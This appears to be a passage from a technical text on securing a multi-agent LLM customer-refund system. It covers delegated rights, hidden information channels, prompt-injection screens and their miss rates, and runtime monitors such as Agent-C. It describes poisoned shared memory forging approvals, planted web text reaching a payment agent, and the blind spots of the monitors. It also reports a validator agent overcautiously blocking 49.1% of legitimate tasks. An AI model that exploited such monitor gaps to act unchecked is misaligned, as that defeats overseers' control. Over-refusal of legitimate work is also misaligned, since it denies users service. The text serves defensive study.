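Changing the prompt of a model used as a screen can invalidate any assumption about what that screen catches. A proof about paths still holds after the refund agent's prompt changes, because it already covers every permitted step the model could choose.

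The shop can store a fingerprint of every prompt, tool definition and permission list with the proof, and refuse to start the system if any of them has changed. This doesn't detect a change in a remote tool's code if the tool's published definition stays the same. For remote tools, the shop needs attestation or must assume the worst case.

Rights may also need to shrink during a run. If a gateway rechecks the chain at every call, revoking the triage agent's token also disables the refund agent's token. But someone has to notice a problem first, and until then every credential in the chain remains valid, even if an attacker controls one of the agents.

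Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, address this interval by separating the rights an agent has received from the rights it may use now. Let D be the rights that the agent received through its delegation path. In simplified notation, the rights it may use at time t are

E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t)

C(t) contains the operations allowed in the current mode of this branch of the work, which can be normal, restricted or "jail". K(t) contains the operations the policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and of relevant agents earlier in the chain. An agent's condition can be normal, degraded, compromised or unavailable.

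An intersection can only remove operations, so E(t) ⊆ D at all times. Rights can return when an agent recovers, but they can't exceed the original grant.

Reports affect the chain in both directions. A report about the triage agent can restrict the refund agent that received a token from it. A report about the research agent can restrict what the triage agent does next in the same case. Applied to the support system, one possible policy would have these effects:

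| Situation | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| A monitor reports that an attacker controls triage | refund can still read orders but can't pay, although its token is valid |
| Triage's status record is missing or too old | refund can't pay |
| A monitor reports hostile text in research's context | research can't open pages or hand over; triage can't issue a payment token for this case |
| The same report, for another customer's case | no change |
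| Refund attempts an operation outside its original token | the system refuses, whatever the reports contain |

The system refuses a payment when a required status record is missing, because a missing record is not evidence that an agent is safe. A failure of the status service would therefore stop all refunds.

Khan and Syed ran no experiments. Their model relies on another program to detect and report attacks, so an undetected attack triggers no restrictions, and a late report can't reverse a completed payment. Someone must also write a policy that specifies which agents matter for which operations. If the policy is too broad, one false report can block much legitimate work, and if it is too narrow, a correct report may not restrict the agent that can do harm. A static check can prove that every payment request passes through this decision procedure, but not that the reports are accurate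 or timely.

### Channels outside the graph

Every claim that a web page cannot influence a refund depends on the graph containing every route from the page to the payment. An extractor can miss a handoff in the code, and some routes aren't in the agents' code at all. For example, the research agent might save a note in a case folder that the refund agent later reads. An error log might also contain text from a web page, and another agent might summarise the log each night.

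A checker can find some of these routes from permissions instead of code. Bishop gives four rules for take-grant graphs under which information can flow without anyone gaining a new right:

| Rule | Existing permissions | New flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post | x can read y, and z can write to y | from z to x |
| Pass | y can read z and write to x | from z to x |
| Spy | x can read y, and y can read z | from z to x |
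| Find | z can write to y, and y can write to x | from z to x |

A rule applies only if the agents involved are active, because a file can't read or write by itself. The checker records each new flow as an extra edge, then reapplies the rules until it finds no new flows.

Suppose the developer has removed the handoff from research to refund, but research can write to the case folder and refund can read it. The post rule gives a flow from research to refund. Research can also read the delivery page, so the spy rule gives a flow from the page to refund. The checker finds both flows whether or not the code ever writes a note.

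This method treats every possible flow as if it had happened, so a folder that all agents can read and write connects all of them. The developer can give each agent its own folder instead. The method still misses flows through timing and through any channel that nobody has listed, such as the error log.

A check at the end of the chain can prevent some harm even when the graph is incomplete. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviewed proposed actions, and an executor that carried them out on a database of email records. All four shared one state object. The test ran each of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times.

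The experiment simulated poisoned shared memory by replacing the validator with a routine that always forged an approval. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe task. When the executor also required a signed token and approval from a separate policy program, it carried out none. The setup guaranteed that the undefended attack would succeed, so the experiment does not estimate how often real attacks on shared memory work.

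The researchers then gave the attacker the signing key and tested the two checks separately, in a single run of the 60 tasks. The policy program alone stopped every unsafe task, while the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign a valid token. In a further test of the full defence, a handwritten policy that received only the proposed action and the resources it would use also stopped every unsafe task. The policy program works here because its decision does not depend on the poisoned memory.

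For the support system, this suggests placing a policy check in front of the payment service and giving the check data that no agent can edit. The check could block an unauthorised payment requested through an unlisted channel, but it wouldn't stop a home address from leaking through that channel. It could also approve a permitted action with the wrong values.

### A screen that misses some attacks

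The proofs about ordering and freshness count a screen as passed even if it has let a planted sentence through.

Suppose a screen misses a fraction p of attacks and an attacker makes n independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% miss rate and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Miss rate | Chance after 20 attempts | Chance after 100 attempts |
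| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 2.8% | 43% | 94% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |

Real attempts may not be independent. If an attacker sends the same text 20 times to a screen that always gives the same answer, the 19 repeats don't improve the chance of passing. An attacker who learns from each rejection may do better than the formula predicts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, one in 20 will pass on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

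Two screens that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent. But if both use the same language model, they may miss the same attacks, and the second screen may add little.

Safin and colleagues tested a screen in their four-agent pipeline that used a language model to remove planted claims before the validator saw them. It succeeded in 97.2% of 180 runs, so the 2.8% miss rate in the middle row of the table comes from about five runs. The test covered one kind of planted claim and one language model, so the miss rate could be very different for other attacks.

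The screen also affected the next agent, the validator. Without the screen, the validator was often overcautious and blocked 49.1% of legitimate tasks. With it, the validator blocked 7.4% of them but approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, up from none. The token and policy checks stopped every unsafe task the validator approved.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent's actions follow a written policy. Across three agent models in retail and airline settings, between 0% and 19.6% of adversarial runs were harmful with DynaGuard in place. The highest rate was 10 of 51 runs. The same agent without a guardrail caused harm in 7 of 51, a difference too small to show that DynaGuard increased harm.

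These figures measure completed harm, not DynaGuard's miss rate. An agent can refuse a harmful request that its guardrail would have allowed, so DynaGuard may have missed more attacks than the figures show.

The shop can limit the damage without knowing the exact miss rate. If each successful attack can cause only one refund of at most 50 euros, then 20 attempts against a screen with a 5% miss rate cost at most 50 euros on average. Ordinary code outside the screen must enforce the limits, and the shop must count attempts across all of an attacker's accounts.

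### The same rule as a runtime monitor

The main remedy for these failures is to enforce the policy at runtime as well. The freshness automaton can serve as the monitor with little change. The monitor stores the automaton's current state, updates it after each screen and each untrusted read, and blocks any event that would lead to the error state.

The monitor follows events instead of predicted paths, so it can apply the rule to an agent that did not exist during the static check, as long as that agent's actions reach the monitor.

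Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, enforces more detailed rules. Developers write them in a small language that can refer to earlier tool calls, their results, and current data held by the tools. A rule for the shop could look like this:

```
before(issue_refund(order=o), True,
       f: find_customer(email=.*),
       state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f))
```

Before any refund of order `o`, an agent must have looked up a customer by email, and that customer must own the order. Another rule can require the refund to go to the original payment method. Agent-C applies such rules as follows:

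1. The language model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C reads the data that the rules need, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to its record of the run, then translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
4. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for some continuation of the run that obeys the rules.
5. If the solver finds one, the call may run. Otherwise, the model has to produce a different call.

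With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard just the rejected part of the output and continue from there, but with a model hosted on a company's server, it has to send a new request. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error for the model to read.

Step 4 allows rules about the future. Suppose the shop requires an agent to close every complaint it opens. Agent-C allows the agent to open one because it can still be closed later. If the model stops first, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error but can't make the model close the complaint. The main theorem therefore guarantees only that runs that end normally obey the rules. A second theorem guarantees that if the run so far can be completed within the rules, it still can be after any call that Agent-C allows.

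Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting. The table gives results for two models from 2025, first without Agent-C and then with it.

| | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules | Adversarial runs that caused harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
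| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |

These models obeyed all the rules in 70% to 93% of ordinary tasks without Agent-C and in every task with it. The theorem predicts this result because the same policies determine both what Agent-C blocks and how the researchers score the run. The completion figures are more informative, but a task counts as failed if the agent finishes it while breaking a rule, so some of the improvement may come from making such runs compliant.

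With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Agent-C raised completion of retail tasks from 25.5% to 53.3%, compared with 37.4% for AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based monitor. On airline tasks, AgentSpec's completion rate was slightly higher than Agent-C's, at 38.7% compared with 35.8%. Ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without any guardrail.

The rules themselves can still be wrong. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them from an English policy document, and the results matched those for handwritten rules. The test used only ordinary retail tasks and one small model, so it doesn't show whether the generated rules would withstand an attack.

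### What the monitor cannot see

Agent-C checks tool calls but not the text of replies. If an agent has legitimately read a customer's address, Agent-C won't stop it from including the address in a message to someone else. It also can't block a payment made by a program that calls the payment service directly.

The analysis models one agent with a fixed set of tools. A rule about `issue_refund` doesn't cover a new tool called `send_credit`, so the shop would need to refuse every tool that its rules don't mention. If each agent had its own monitor, the research agent's monitor could record that the agent had read the delivery page while the refund agent's monitor stayed in the clean state. The monitors need a shared record that includes text reaching any agent through files or memory.

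Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If two refund agents handle the same order at once, each monitor could find that the shop has not yet refunded it, and both could approve the payment. To prevent this, the payment service has to check and update the order in one indivisible operation.

A monitor cannot determine from a single run whether a web page changed the agent's decision, so it has to treat the decision as influenced by the page, which leads to label creep.

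A monitor also can't warn the developer about a path that no run has taken. Suppose the shop adopts the rule about `find_customer`, but neither the refund agent nor any agent before it has that tool. The monitor would let each case proceed to the refund agent and then refuse every payment. A search of the delegation graph would show before deployment that no path to `issue_refund` can satisfy the rule.
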